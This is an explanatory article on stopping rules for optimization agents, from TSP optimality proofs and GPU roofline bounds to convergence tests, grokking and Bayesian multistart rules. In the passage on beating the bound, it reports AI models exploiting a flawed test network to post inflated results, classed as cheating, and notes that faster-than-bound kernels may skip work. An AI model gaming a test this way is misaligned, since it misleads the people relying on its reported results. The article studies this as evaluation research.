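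According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the table of walking times on December 10, 2024, and within an hour had a tour 0.09% longer than the optimum. The next day he merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, and within a few days three independent runs of his program had reached the same length. By then the team was confident that the tour was very close to optimal, partly because a similar result for 40,426 shops in Japan had turned out to be exactly optimal. But Helsgaun's program gives no lower bound on tour length, and the team needed about two more months to prove that the Korean tour was the shortest.

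For the proof, the team used a relaxation that keeps only some of the constraints on real tours and lets a tour include a fraction of a link between two bars. The fractions at each bar must add up to two, for one link in and one link out. The links that connect any group of bars to the rest must also add up to at least two, which prevents the route from breaking into separate loops. When the shortest fractional solution is not a real tour, the solver adds a constraint, called a cutting plane, that every real tour satisfies but this solution violates. Each cutting plane can raise the lower bound on the tour's length. When cutting planes no longer raise the bound enough, the solver branches, for example by treating tours that use a certain link separately from tours that don't.

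The computation took roughly 44 years of processor time. The branch-and-bound search accounted for 10.2 of those years and needed 2,121 subproblems, whereas a 2021 proof for 57,912 Dutch monuments had needed 386,025 subproblems. The team had put more work into the relaxation to reduce the number of subproblems, but it couldn't rule out that it had been lucky with this set of bars. The early tour also helped, because the solver could discard any subproblem whose bound ruled out a shorter tour.

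The Korean tour was already known by December 11. The two months of proof did not shorten it, but they turned a well-supported belief that it was optimal into a certainty. Such a delay is typical of these large tours. According to the University of Waterloo, the team needed another eight weeks after finding the Japanese tour to prove it optimal. The Korean tour is the largest solved example on a road map, but the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes a slightly larger one from chip design, solved in 2005 and 2006.

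For still larger problems, the gap may stay open for decades. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks the best known tour of 1,904,711 places around the world. The current record, from October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long. It is 44 metres shorter than the previous record, which stood for more than four years. The best lower bound dates from 2007 and is 3,538 kilometres shorter than the tour, so the tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. This guarantee is strong, but the gap is about 80,000 times the last improvement. The slow progress suggests that much of the gap is due to a loose bound, but doesn't prove it.

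### Speed limits for programs

An agent that improves software usually can't write down constraints that describe all correct programs, but it can still get a bound from something every correct program must do. Suppose the record-matching program has to read its whole test file, and the disk needs 0.8 seconds to deliver it, so no version can run in less than 0.8 seconds. For the current 12.4-second version, this bound is correct but nearly useless, because it allows savings of up to 11.6 seconds when only 3.4 are really possible. Once the company permits C and the time drops to 1 second, the same bound becomes very informative, because at most 0.2 seconds can still be saved.

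For programs that run on GPUs, engineers use a more detailed version called the roofline bound, or the "speed of light". A GPU has a peak rate at which it can do arithmetic and a bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data between its main memory and the chip. A program must do its arithmetic and move its data, so its running time is at least

$$T_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak rate}},\;\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bandwidth}}\right).$$

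The formula takes the larger time instead of the sum because the chip can calculate while it moves data. In the best case the two overlap completely, and the slower one determines the total.

A GPU might perform at most 100 trillion operations per second and move at most 2 trillion bytes per second. On that GPU, a kernel (a small GPU program) that needs 150 billion operations and moves 5 billion bytes needs at least 1.5 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 2.5 milliseconds for the data. The lower bound on its running time is therefore 2.5 milliseconds, and faster arithmetic alone would not reduce it. If the kernel takes 3.0 milliseconds, an agent can save at most 0.5 milliseconds, or 17% of the running time, so an agent that hoped to double the speed can stop without another trial.

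The real headroom may be smaller than 17%, because the bound assumes ideal conditions. It usually counts each piece of data as moved once, but the chip's fast memory may be too small to hold everything, in which case the kernel has to fetch some data again. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that calculates bounds with and without this effect. On tasks with a single operation, ordinary code took on average 4.3 times as long as the simple bound but only 1.9 times as long as the bound that allows for limited on-chip memory, so much of the apparent room for improvement was unachievable.

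Overestimating the minimum work is worse for a stopping decision than underestimating it. If an agent counts work that a better program could avoid, other programs can beat its "bound", and the agent may stop far too early. For example, a program that does two operations one after the other may write an intermediate result to memory and read it back, while a program that fuses them keeps the result on the chip. In one small example from *SOLAR*, fusing cuts the data moved from 2.03 to 0.99 megabytes and the minimum time from 1.00 to 0.82 microseconds. The order of operations also matters: *SOLAR* found that multiplying a chain of four matrices from an attention layer in the best order takes 2.04 times fewer operations than working from left to right.

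Agents also make errors when they estimate bounds. Huang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the bound directly for 270 tasks. It was right on 83% of them, but on only 38% of the tasks that combined many operations into part of a neural network. Of its 46 errors, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten. *SOLAR* therefore uses the language model only to translate the program into a simpler form, runs both versions to check that their outputs match, and calculates the bound with ordinary code.

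### Stopping near the limit

A bound helps an agent decide when to stop, even if the agent never reaches it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 59 problems from KernelBench, a public collection of GPU programming tasks. The agents had 40 attempts at each problem, and the researchers then replayed the logs to see what would have happened if the agents had stopped earlier.

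They tried two stopping rules, which applied only after the agent had beaten PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The first ended work on a problem when the best kernel's time was within a set percentage of the bound. For example, the kernel that takes 3.0 milliseconds is within 25% of its 2.5-millisecond bound. The second, a no-progress rule, ended work after a fixed number of attempts without improvement. The results below are for the agent based on GPT-5.2 with all of the researchers' aids. Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for, and "speedup kept" compares the average speedup over PyTorch with that of the full 40 attempts.

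| The agent stops when its best kernel is | Tokens saved | Speedup kept |
|---|---|---|
| within 25% of the bound | 15% | 99.6% |
| within 100% of the bound | 20% | 97% |
| within 300% of the bound | 42% | 90% |
| within 25%, or after 16 attempts without progress | 33% | 96% |
| within 100%, or after 16 attempts without progress | 36% | 94% |
| within 100%, or after 4 attempts without progress | 61% | 85% |

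The 25% rule loses very little speedup because, if the bound is right, a kernel within 25% of it can become at most 1.25 times faster. The four-attempt rule doesn't limit the possible loss in this way. Adding it to the 100% rule triples the token savings, but the agent also abandons kernels that would have improved a lot on a later attempt. Whether using 61% fewer tokens is worth losing 15% of the speedup depends on how often the kernels will run.

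The bound saved little when the agent was too weak to get near it. For the smaller model GPT-5-mini, raising the threshold from 25% to 300% made almost no difference to cost or speed, while the four-attempt rule saved about 30% of the tokens. Hari and colleagues compared many combinations of rules on the same logs they used to measure the savings, so the best combination may do less well on new problems. They leave predicting a good rule in advance to future work.

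### What a plateau means when the limit is known

The no-progress rule treats all plateaus alike, but a bound can help distinguish a search with little left to find from one that is stuck. *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a system of language models that writes kernels for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The paper reports each kernel's speed as a percentage of the peak given by a roofline calculation, and identifies two causes of plateaus.

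The first was closeness to the peak. One kernel stopped improving after the seventh round of search, although the system kept trying new ways to move data and use the chip. The kernel had by then reached about 82% of the peak, so its running time could fall by at most about another 18%. Another kernel started at about 83% and barely improved.

The second cause was ineffective exploration. On one task, the system found hardly any changes that affected performance, and three rounds in a row produced no correct kernel. The task used matrices only half as wide as the chip's hardware is built for, so it was hard to use the chip fully with the available programming tools. A better search might close the gap between such a kernel and the peak, or the peak might be out of reach for matrices of that size. *AccelOpt* also includes runs that improved again after a plateau.

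Without a bound, people often judge a solution by comparing it with an expert's, but a solution can beat the expert's and still leave much to gain. In *AccelOpt*, the best human-written kernel for one part of a language model reached 52.7% of the peak and the system's kernel reached 54.6%. The bound would still allow the system's kernel to become 1.8 times faster.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *KernelShift*, had AI agents optimize 79 kernels for a type of Arm processor and compared the results with expert code from public libraries. The faster the expert code was relative to plain, unoptimized code, the less the agents tended to gain over it (rank correlation −0.69). In one case, the expert code was only 1.3 times faster than plain code, and the agents typically beat it by a factor of 6. For some matrix operations, the expert code was 25 to 29 times faster than plain code, and the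 agents reached only 57% to 69% of its speed.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because the expert's running time is used to calculate both quantities. A slow expert lowers the expert's own speedup and raises the agent's. For the same reason, a win over an expert is poor evidence about the limit. The same agent could win by a factor of 6 or lose, depending on how much effort someone had put into the library.

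*SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 GPU problems from NVIDIA, scores kernels against a roofline bound. A kernel gets 0.5 if it matches a reference version and 1.0 if it reaches the bound. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report a median score of 0.732 for kernels written by their own agent. This score shows that a substantial gap to the hardware limit remained on the typical problem, which a speedup over the reference would not have shown.

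### When a correct solution beats the bound

A roofline bound is a proven speed limit only for programs that do a given number of operations at a given rate and move a given amount of data. A correct program can beat the bound by doing fewer operations, using faster hardware units or moving less data. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents now do this often. The study asked 28 models to convert 30 small scientific programs into GPU code, without a budget limit, and compared the results with roofline bounds that researchers had checked. Correct solutions from one model, Gemini 4 Neon, ran on average at twice the speed the bounds supposedly allowed.

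In 66 correct solutions, the agents beat the bound by changing the number format. The bounds for most programs assumed 32-bit arithmetic, which the GPU can do at 75 trillion operations per second. Its matrix-multiplication units can reach 2,250 trillion per second in 16-bit formats. A program can split each 32-bit number into shorter parts, multiply the parts on these units and combine the results. Because the units are 30 times faster, the multiplication is still more than three times as fast even if it takes nine steps instead of one. All 66 solutions met the accuracy requirements.

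Another 37 solutions moved less data than the bound assumed. All were for programs that update every point of a grid from its neighbours' values at each step. The bound assumed that the program moves the whole grid to and from main memory at every step. The agents instead loaded a piece of the grid and calculated several steps before writing it back, a known technique called temporal blocking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it to beat the bound by a factor of 12 on a program called jacobi-1d.

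The largest gains came from changing the algorithm. Nineteen solutions did this, and 15 of them beat the bound. Gemini 4 Neon's version of jacobi-1d beat it by a factor of 201. The original program performs 662 steps, each replacing every value with the same weighted average of itself and its neighbours. If we write the grid as a sum of waves, each step multiplies each wave by a fixed factor $g$. All 662 steps multiply it by $g^{662}$, which the new program can calculate directly. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the new program's work hardly depends on that number.

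Such a shortcut is useful only if nobody needs the intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues checked only the final state, but some real simulations need every state along the way. On a similar three-dimensional problem, Gemini's shortcut was faster than the researchers' fastest step-by-step program only when it could skip at least 256 steps at once.

The bound for jacobi-1d also shows that a reasonable estimate can be mistaken for a limit. Two AI models had agreed on bounds for all 30 programs, and the researchers then revised nine. For jacobi-1d, the models had counted one transfer of the grid for the whole run, but the researchers counted one at every step because the grid was too large to fit on the chip. At the GPU's published speeds, this change makes the minimum time about 26 times longer. By the original bound, Sonnet's solution would have reached less than half the maximum speed,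 and Gemini's would still have exceeded the maximum almost eightfold.

The revised figure is probably a better prediction of what an ordinary step-by-step program can achieve, but it is a worse bound. An agent that matched it and concluded that nothing better exists would have missed a 201-fold improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same kind of mistake about memory on Anthropic's hiring test.

A result that beats the bound can also be a sign of cheating. Hari and colleagues treat any kernel that is more than 10% faster than the bound as suspicious, because it may have skipped part of the work. In *Omokage*, this rule would flag many legitimate solutions too. Beating the bound means that at least one assumption behind it is false or that the measurement is wrong, and someone has to read the code to find out which.

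In an earlier round of *Omokage*, for example, four models beat the bound by factors of 24 to 78 on a program that finds the shortest paths between all points of a network. The randomly generated test network had so many zero-length links that every shortest path had length zero, and the models exploited this. The researchers classed these solutions as cheating and replaced the network with measured delays between computers on the internet. When they ran all the agents again, none beat the bound on that program.

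## Convergence tests and rules based on lack of progress

An agent without a useful bound usually judges from the search itself whether it has finished. It can measure how steep the objective still is, how long ago its best solution last improved, or whether separate runs agree. Of these, the agent can use only the steepness to prove that little improvement is left, and only if it also knows something about the objective's shape.

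### What a small gradient proves

The gradient of a smooth function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. Every slope is zero at an unconstrained minimum, so many programs stop when the gradient's length, or norm, falls below a threshold such as 0.001.

How much headroom remains at that point depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. Romberg (2015), in *Unconstrained minimization of smooth functions*, derives a bound for functions whose curvature is at least some positive number $m$ everywhere and in every direction:

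1. Let $g$ be the gradient at the incumbent $x$. Because the function curves upwards at least as fast as $m$, its value at any other point $y$ is at least $f(x)+g\cdot(y-x)+\frac{m}{2}\|y-x\|^2$.
2. This expression describes a bowl whose lowest point is at $y=x-g/m$. Its value there is $f(x)-\|g\|^2/(2m)$.
3. No point can have a lower value than that, so the headroom is at most $\|g\|^2/(2m)$.

A gradient of 0.001 means the headroom is at most 0.0000005 if $m=1$, but it could be as much as 0.5 if $m=0.000001$. The function $f(x)=0.0000005\,x^2$ reaches that limit at $x=1000$, where its slope is 0.001 and its value is 0.5 above its minimum of 0.

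The agent therefore needs to know $m$ as well as the gradient. Sometimes it does, because many statistical methods guarantee a minimum curvature by adding a penalty to a convex objective. If it doesn't know $m$, a small gradient shows only that the objective is nearly flat at the incumbent. Whether a gradient counts as small also depends on the units. Measuring a cost in cents instead of dollars makes the gradient 100 times larger at the same point.

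### Level ground that is not a minimum

With constraints, the best solution often has a gradient far from zero. The factory in the previous section earns 3 per tonne of one product and 2 per tonne of the other, so the slopes of its earnings are 3 and 2 at every plan, including the optimal one. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the gradient test to such problems. The solution must satisfy every constraint, and the objective's slopes must equal a weighted sum of the constraints' slopes, with non-negative weights called multipliers. A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint has no slack. At the factory's optimum, the multipliers are 2 for $x+y\le 4$ and 1 for $x\le 3$, because $2\times(1,1)+1\times(1,0)=(3,2)$.

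In a convex problem, a solution that meets the KKT conditions is a global optimum. In other problems, under mild assumptions about the constraints, every local optimum meets them, but so do some solutions that aren't local optima. For example, the function $x^2-y^2$ has a saddle point at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the function falls in both directions along the $y$-axis.

Checking the curvature reveals this saddle, but it doesn't reveal every saddle. At the origin, $x^2-y^4$ has curvature 2 along the $x$-axis and 0 along the $y$-axis, so no curvature is negative, but the function still falls along the $y$-axis. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, note that a point may fail to be a local minimum even if the function doesn't fall along any straight line from it. For example, $(y-x^2)(y-2x^2)$ rises at first along every straight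 line from the origin, but along the curve $y=1.5x^2$ it equals $-0.25x^4$, so it falls.

With many variables, ruling out all such escapes can take an impractical amount of computation. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved this for a class of problems with simple constraints. Suppose every term of the objective is a square or a product of two variables, such as $x^2-4xy+y^2$, and no variable may be negative. The value at the origin is 0. At $x=y=1$ it is −2, and shrinking both variables a thousandfold gives −0.000002, which is still negative. So if any allowed point has a negative value, there are others arbitrarily close to the origin. To confirm that the origin is a local minimum, the agent therefore has to rule out negative values at every allowed point, however far away.

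That question can be as hard as well-known problems about networks. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, use a known method to turn a network of people into such an objective. The origin is a local minimum exactly when no group of more than $k$ people in the network are all strangers to one another. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can decide this efficiently for every network. The paper also shows that, under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can always find a local minimum of a quadratic function under linear constraints, or even a point near one. This result settled a question from a 1992 list of open problems.

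These results concern the worst case. For a smooth function without constraints, zero gradient and positive curvature in every direction prove that a point is a local minimum, and a computer can check both quickly. The difficult cases have zero curvature in some direction.

The record-matching program has no gradient because code cannot change by infinitesimal amounts. But if the agent has a finite list of possible single edits, it can prove that the 12.4-second version is a local optimum by trying them all.

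### Windows and tolerances

A no-progress rule needs only a record of past values. It ends the search after a set number of trials without improvement, called the window. A gain counts as an improvement only if it is at least as large as a set tolerance.

A tolerance can end a search that is progressing slowly but steadily. Suppose an agent minimizes $0.0000005\,x^2$ from $x=1000$ by gradient descent, moving downhill at each step by the slope times a step size of 1. That step size is reasonable if the problem has other, much steeper variables. The first step lowers the value by about 0.000001. A rule that demands a gain of 0.001 every 100 steps would stop the agent after the first 100, with headroom of about 0.5. Halving that headroom would take about 347,000 steps. Without a tolerance, noise can prolong a search that is no longer making progress. If the running time of the record-matching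 program varies by a few hundredths of a second, a lucky measurement can look like an improvement and restart the window.

Any choice of window assumes something about how long improvements take to arrive. If each trial has a one-in-fifty chance of improving the incumbent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%. With a 60-trial window, the agent faces this risk of stopping again after every improvement, so if it needs ten more, it has a 97% chance of stopping before it finds them all. Reducing the risk to 1% per improvement would require a window of 228 trials.

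In most searches the waits between improvements also grow longer. Suppose each trial is an independent random draw and ties are impossible. The best of 150 trials is then equally likely to be any of them, so it has a 60% chance of being among the first 90. A plateau from trial 91 to trial 150, like the one in the record-matching log, would therefore be more likely than not even if the program could be made faster without limit. After 1,000 trials, the chance that the next 60 bring no improvement is 94%. A fixed window will eventually end such a search, however much improvement remains possible. A window that grows in proportion to the number of trials doesn't become easier to trigger as the search continues. Agents that learn from earlier trials don't sample independently, so their waits may grow faster or slower. A window is safe only if someone has checked it on similar searches. The four-attempt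 window in the GPU experiments, for example, was too short for some kernels.

A fixed budget has a similar weakness. Zielinski and Laur (2008), in *Stopping Criteria for Differential Evolution in Constrained Single-Objective Optimization*, note that people have to find a suitable budget by trial and error, and that the number of trials a randomized search needs can vary widely between runs. They tested stopping rules for a method that keeps a population of candidates. The best rule was based on the spread of the candidates' objective values.

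### Eleven stopping criteria on 360 problems

CMA-ES is a widely used evolutionary algorithm for objectives that an agent can evaluate but not analyse. In each round it samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the better ones. Its standard software stops as soon as any of several criteria is met. *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES* (Tanabe, 2026) measures how well 11 of these criteria work.

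The study used 15 versions of each of 24 test functions, for 360 runs per setting. The 54 settings combined six problem sizes, from 2 to 40 variables, with nine sample sizes, from the default to 256 times the default. Tanabe let each run continue after a criterion had triggered, usually up to 100,000 evaluations per variable, and recorded when the incumbent last improved, which is when an ideal criterion would trigger.

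In one run with 10 variables, the last improvement came after 4,536 evaluations. A criterion called tolfun triggered after 3,580, so it would have missed some improvement. Another, tolstagnation, triggered after 7,000 and would have wasted 2,464 evaluations. Four of the criteria give an idea of the results:

| Criterion | Triggers when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tolflatfitness | about three quarters of the sample tie for the best value | most often the first to trigger; less accurate with more variables |
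| tolfun | the values in the sample, and the best values of recent rounds, differ by less than $10^{-11}$ | often first; often too early with many variables |
| tolfunhist | the best values of recent rounds differ by less than $10^{-12}$ | among the most accurate, but often too early with many variables |
| tolx | the distribution has shrunk to less than about $10^{-11}$ in every direction | rarely first except with small samples |

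Stopping as soon as any criterion triggered was about as accurate as using tolfunhist, the best single criterion. With the default sample size, every criterion triggered too early in at least one of the 360 runs. Most criteria based on the state of the distribution rather than the objective values triggered too late, perhaps because their designers also wanted them to prevent crashes.

The study's accuracy score counts only evaluations, so it penalizes stopping 1,000 evaluations too early as much as stopping 1,000 too late, regardless of how much improvement the early stop misses. In a run that has settled into the wrong local minimum, that improvement might be in the twelfth decimal place. The "ideal" stopping point is also ideal only for that run. The 10-variable run never reached the true minimum, so a criterion that stopped it at evaluation 4,536 would have scored perfectly even though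 the best solution found was not optimal. Tanabe's results are therefore evidence about the claim "this procedure will not find it", where the procedure is a single run.

The units of the objective also affect when CMA-ES stops. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of its candidates, so multiplying all objective values by 1,000 doesn't change where it searches. But the tolfun stopping rule compares differences in objective value with a fixed number, so it would trigger later.

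### Changing the search instead of ending it

Users of CMA-ES often treat a triggered criterion as a signal to restart, for example with a sample twice as large. *ExpEvolve*, a search system based on language models, also responds to a plateau by changing how it searches. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpEvolve*, tested it on 11 mathematical problems, with 200 programs per run in either 20 rounds of 10 or 10 rounds of 20. After a short warm-up, the system declares a plateau when the best score has changed by less than about 0.01% over the last 40 programs. It then does the following:

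1. A language model reads the eight best programs and lists design ideas that they share.
2. The model judges which of the other ideas on record make sense only in combination with these.
3. The system stops recommending the dependent ideas and tells the model that the search has stalled on this combination.
4. It gives more of its trials to random exploration and shows the model examples built on different ideas.

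As soon as the best score improves, the system undoes all these changes.

Chen and colleagues justify the method with a theorem. Suppose two ideas occur together in every program the agent has tried. The agent can't tell from the scores which of the two matters, however many more programs with both it tries. It has to try a program with only one of them.

With 20 rounds of 10 programs, *ExpEvolve* had a better average score on 10 of the 11 problems than the simpler system it builds on, and tied on the other. Each average covers only three runs, and *ExpEvolve* also differs from the simpler system when there is no plateau, so the comparison doesn't show how much the plateau response contributed.

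### When independent runs agree

An agent can also start several searches from different places and compare where they end. Statisticians have a standard version of this check for Markov chain sampling, which explores a probability distribution by a random walk. The Gelman-Rubin statistic, from 1992, compares the variation between several such walks, or chains, with the variation within them. If each chain has $n$ draws, $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $V$ is the variance of the chains' averages, then

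$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{n-1}{n}W+V}{W}}.$$

Suppose four chains of 1,000 draws each have a within-chain variance of 1. If two chains stay near 0 and the other two near 10, the variance of the chain means, $V$, is 33.3 and $\hat R$ is about 5.9, so at least some chains have missed part of the distribution. If all four stay near 0, $V$ is close to zero and $\hat R$ is about 1.00. Users traditionally accepted $\hat R$ values below 1.1, but newer advice is to require values below 1.01.

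Now suppose that half of the distribution's probability lies near 0 and half near 10, but all four chains start near 0 and never reach the region near 10. The statistic is still about 1.00, even though the chains have missed half the distribution. Gelman and Rubin therefore advised starting the chains far apart, but that helps only if some chain starts close enough to reach the missing region.

The same weakness affects optimization. Two runs that end at the same value may both have missed the optimum, whereas different values show that at least the worse run missed it. Three independent runs found the same length for the walk to 81,998 bars in South Korea, and the later proof showed that it was the shortest possible. One problem in the tests by Chen and colleagues was to fit as many spheres as possible around a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, with each one touching it.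 With 10 rounds of 20 programs, all three runs of *ExpEvolve* and all three runs of the simpler system ended at 582 spheres, although AlphaEvolve had already found an arrangement of 593. The six runs used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they may have missed the better arrangement for the same reason.

### A plateau that ended late

Neural networks sometimes improve long after a no-progress rule would have ended training. In grokking, a network first learns its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) credits Power and colleagues with the first systematic account of grokking, in 2022.

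*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) describes a network trained to tell whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). The network fitted all its training examples by epoch 375 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its accuracy on new examples reached 95% only around epoch 9,625. A rule that stopped training after 4,000 epochs without improvement in this accuracy would probably have ended the run less than halfway through.

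Later work found that networks change internally during the plateau. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a study by Nanda and colleagues (2023) of networks that learn addition on a clock face. The part that computes the general rule grew gradually during the plateau. Accuracy jumped when that part was complete, and the network then removed the parts that had memorized examples. Varma and colleagues (2023) attributed the switch to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's parameters and so favours the more efficient of two solutions. Their theory correctly predicted that a network can later lose the general rule.

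An agent would have difficulty monitoring such hidden progress to decide whether to continue, because researchers usually work out what to measure by reverse-engineering a network that has already succeeded. When Lin and Wang tried measures from earlier studies on the odd-even task, the best one signaled improvement only about 50 epochs in advance, after a plateau of thousands.

In their own experiment, Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of improvement. They briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different moments in 70 runs on three tasks, which produced 239,260 variants, and recorded when each variant learned the general rule. Early in the plateau, the effects followed no stable order. In the odd-even run, starting around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, a stronger increase consistently brought the improvement forward and a stronger decrease delayed it, although accuracy on new examples was still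 at chance. This sign can't serve as a stopping test in its present form because the researchers could see it only by training the variants until they improved. They also chose runs that showed clear grokking, so the experiment doesn't show how often a long plateau ends in grokking.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a theory in which the length of a training plateau can be inversely proportional to the strength of the signal in the data. In this theory, if the signal is weaker than a threshold that depends on the target accuracy, the network almost certainly never reaches that accuracy.

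## Estimating from random samples what has been missed

A no-progress rule depends on an assumption about how long improvements take to arrive. An agent doesn't have to guess this if its trials are independent random draws from the same distribution, so that earlier results don't influence later ones. Examples include trying random settings of a machine and running separate local searches from random starting points.

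### The chance of a new best

Suppose an agent has made $n$ random draws and can afford $m$ more. If values vary continuously, so that ties don't occur, the chance that at least one new draw beats the incumbent is

$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

The proof needs no other fact about the distribution:

1. Line up all $n+m$ draws in the order in which the agent makes them.
2. The draws are independent and come from the same distribution, so the best of them is equally likely to be in any position.
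3. The new draws fill $m$ of the $n+m$ positions, and the agent gets a new best exactly when the overall best is in one of those.

After 100 draws, another 100 have a 50% chance of producing a new best, and another 10 have a 9% chance. If the record-matching agent's 150 trials had been independent random versions of the program, its remaining 50 trials would have a 25% chance of producing a new best.

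The formula doesn't include the length of the plateau. The chance is 25% whether the last improvement came at draw 149 or at draw 3, because the order of the first 150 values is independent of whether the best of all 200 is among them. For independent draws, a no-progress rule therefore depends on something irrelevant.

To have an even chance of finding a new best, the agent needs as many new draws as it has already made. The average wait for a new best is infinite, because extremely long waits are not rare enough to keep the average finite. If ties are possible, the formula gives only an upper limit on the chance of a new best, since an agent that has already drawn the fastest version can draw it again but can't beat it.

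### How good the best draw is likely to be

The agent can also calculate how its best draw probably ranks among all the solutions it could have drawn. Each draw has a chance $p$ of landing in the best share $p$ of the distribution. All $n$ draws miss that share with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one lands in it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an agent draws 59 solutions at random, it can be 95% confident that the best of them is in the top 5% of all allowed solutions. Törn calculates that the agent needs 2,995 draws to have the same confidence for the top 0.1%. These numbers are the same whether there are a thousand allowed solutions or infinitely many.

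Rinnooy Kan and Timmer's *Stochastic Global Optimization Methods Part I* traces the formula to a 1958 paper by Brooks and warns that a solution in the top share may still be considerably worse than the optimum. This is a particular problem with many variables. With ten variables, a region that contains 5% of all settings can span 74% of each variable's range, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. The agent would need about 30 billion draws to have a 95% chance of landing in a region that spans a tenth of each range.

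Neither formula gives the size of a possible improvement. Suppose random versions of one program take anywhere from 12 to 20 seconds, with all times equally likely. The top 5% are then within 0.4 seconds of the minimum, so after 59 draws the headroom is probably below 0.4 seconds. A second program behaves the same way, except that one version in a thousand takes about 9 seconds. An agent that makes 59 draws has a 94% chance of missing every fast version. Its log would then look like the first program's, but its headroom would be at least 3 seconds. For both programs, the chance of a new best in the next 59 draws is 50%, and the best draw is in the top 5% with 95% confidence.

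"Top 5%" also refers only to the solutions that the agent's method produces, weighted by how often it produces them. If the agent draws random single edits, its best draw is probably among the top 5% of single edits, but that ranking doesn't include a hash table that takes five edits to add.

### How many optima the searches have missed

Many methods improve each random draw before comparing it with the others. In the Multistart method, the agent picks starting points at random and runs a local search from each one until it reaches a local optimum. Different starts often lead to the same optimum. After $n$ searches, the agent has found $w$ distinct optima and wants to know how many others exist.

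The results of the searches can't answer this by themselves. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, found that the number of optima that makes the observed results most likely is infinite, whatever the results are. They therefore start from a prior, a set of probabilities that the agent assigns before searching. In their prior, every total number of optima is equally likely. For any given number, every way of dividing the starting points among the optima's regions of attraction is equally likely too. Bayes' rule then gives surprisingly simple results. The expected total number of optima is

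$$\frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2},$$

the chance that the next search finds a new optimum is

$$\frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)},$$

and the chance that the agent has found them all is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{w}\frac{n-1-i}{n-1+i}.$$

Their model also implies that the expected share of optima still unseen is $w/(n-1)$. If every optimum is equally likely to be the best, this share is also the chance that the agent has missed the best one. The table shows the results for an agent that finds five optima in its first 20 searches and no others in the next 47.

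| | After 20 searches | After 67 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total number of optima | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Chance that the next search finds a new one | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| Chance that the best optimum is still unseen | 26% | 7.6% |
| Chance that the agent has found all optima | 20% | 63% |

After 20 searches, the next search will probably find nothing new, but the agent has probably not found everything. If it reports only one of these conclusions, it will mislead its user.

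Under the simplest of Boender and Rinnooy Kan's stopping rules, the agent stops when the expected total number of optima, rounded to a whole number, equals the number found. With five optima found, this happens at search 67, when there is still a 37% chance that something is missing. If a sixth turns up, the agent has to continue until search 92. The rule requires $2w^2+3w+2$ searches when $w$ optima have been found, so a function with 400 optima needs more than 320,000.

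Their other rules weigh the unseen optima against the effort of searching. Each search costs one unit, and the user chooses a penalty for what is missing when the search ends:

- a fixed amount if any optimum is missing
- an amount for each missing optimum
- an amount proportional to the share of optima that are missing
- an amount proportional to the share of starting points that lead to missing optima

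The next search either finds a new optimum or doesn't, and the agent knows the probability of each. For every penalty except the one per missing optimum, there is a number of searches after which another is never worthwhile. Boender and Rinnooy Kan work backwards from that point and tabulate the right decision for every combination of $n$ and $w$. With a penalty per missing optimum no such point exists, so they look only one search ahead. If the penalty is 100 units per missing optimum, another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of finding a new one exceeds 1%. An agent that has found five optima would stop after 56 searches.

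Boender and Rinnooy Kan tried these rules on seven standard test functions with between 2 and 10 optima. The search ran longest under the fixed penalty and shortest under the penalty based on starting points. On the function with ten optima, only the fixed penalty kept the search going long enough to find all ten, and that search ran about twice as long as necessary. Finding one more optimum typically took about as many searches as the agent had already made.

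On harder functions, much depends on the prior. Lagaris and Tsoulos, in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization*, ran the simple rule 100 times on each of 21 functions. On one function, it found all 527 optima using 14.2 million function evaluations, while one of their own rules did so with 240,000. On another function, with 100 optima, the simple rule stopped after finding 12 on average. An agent that stops at 12 has made 326 searches and puts the expected total at 12.5.

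Most of the missing optima in that case evidently had tiny regions of attraction. Another of Lagaris and Tsoulos's rules found 95 of the 100, but needed 1,100 times as many evaluations. The agent may therefore have been reasonable to give the next search a low chance of finding a new optimum, even though its estimate of the total was badly wrong. But that doesn't help the agent if the best optimum is among the 88 it missed.

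### Counting what turned up only once

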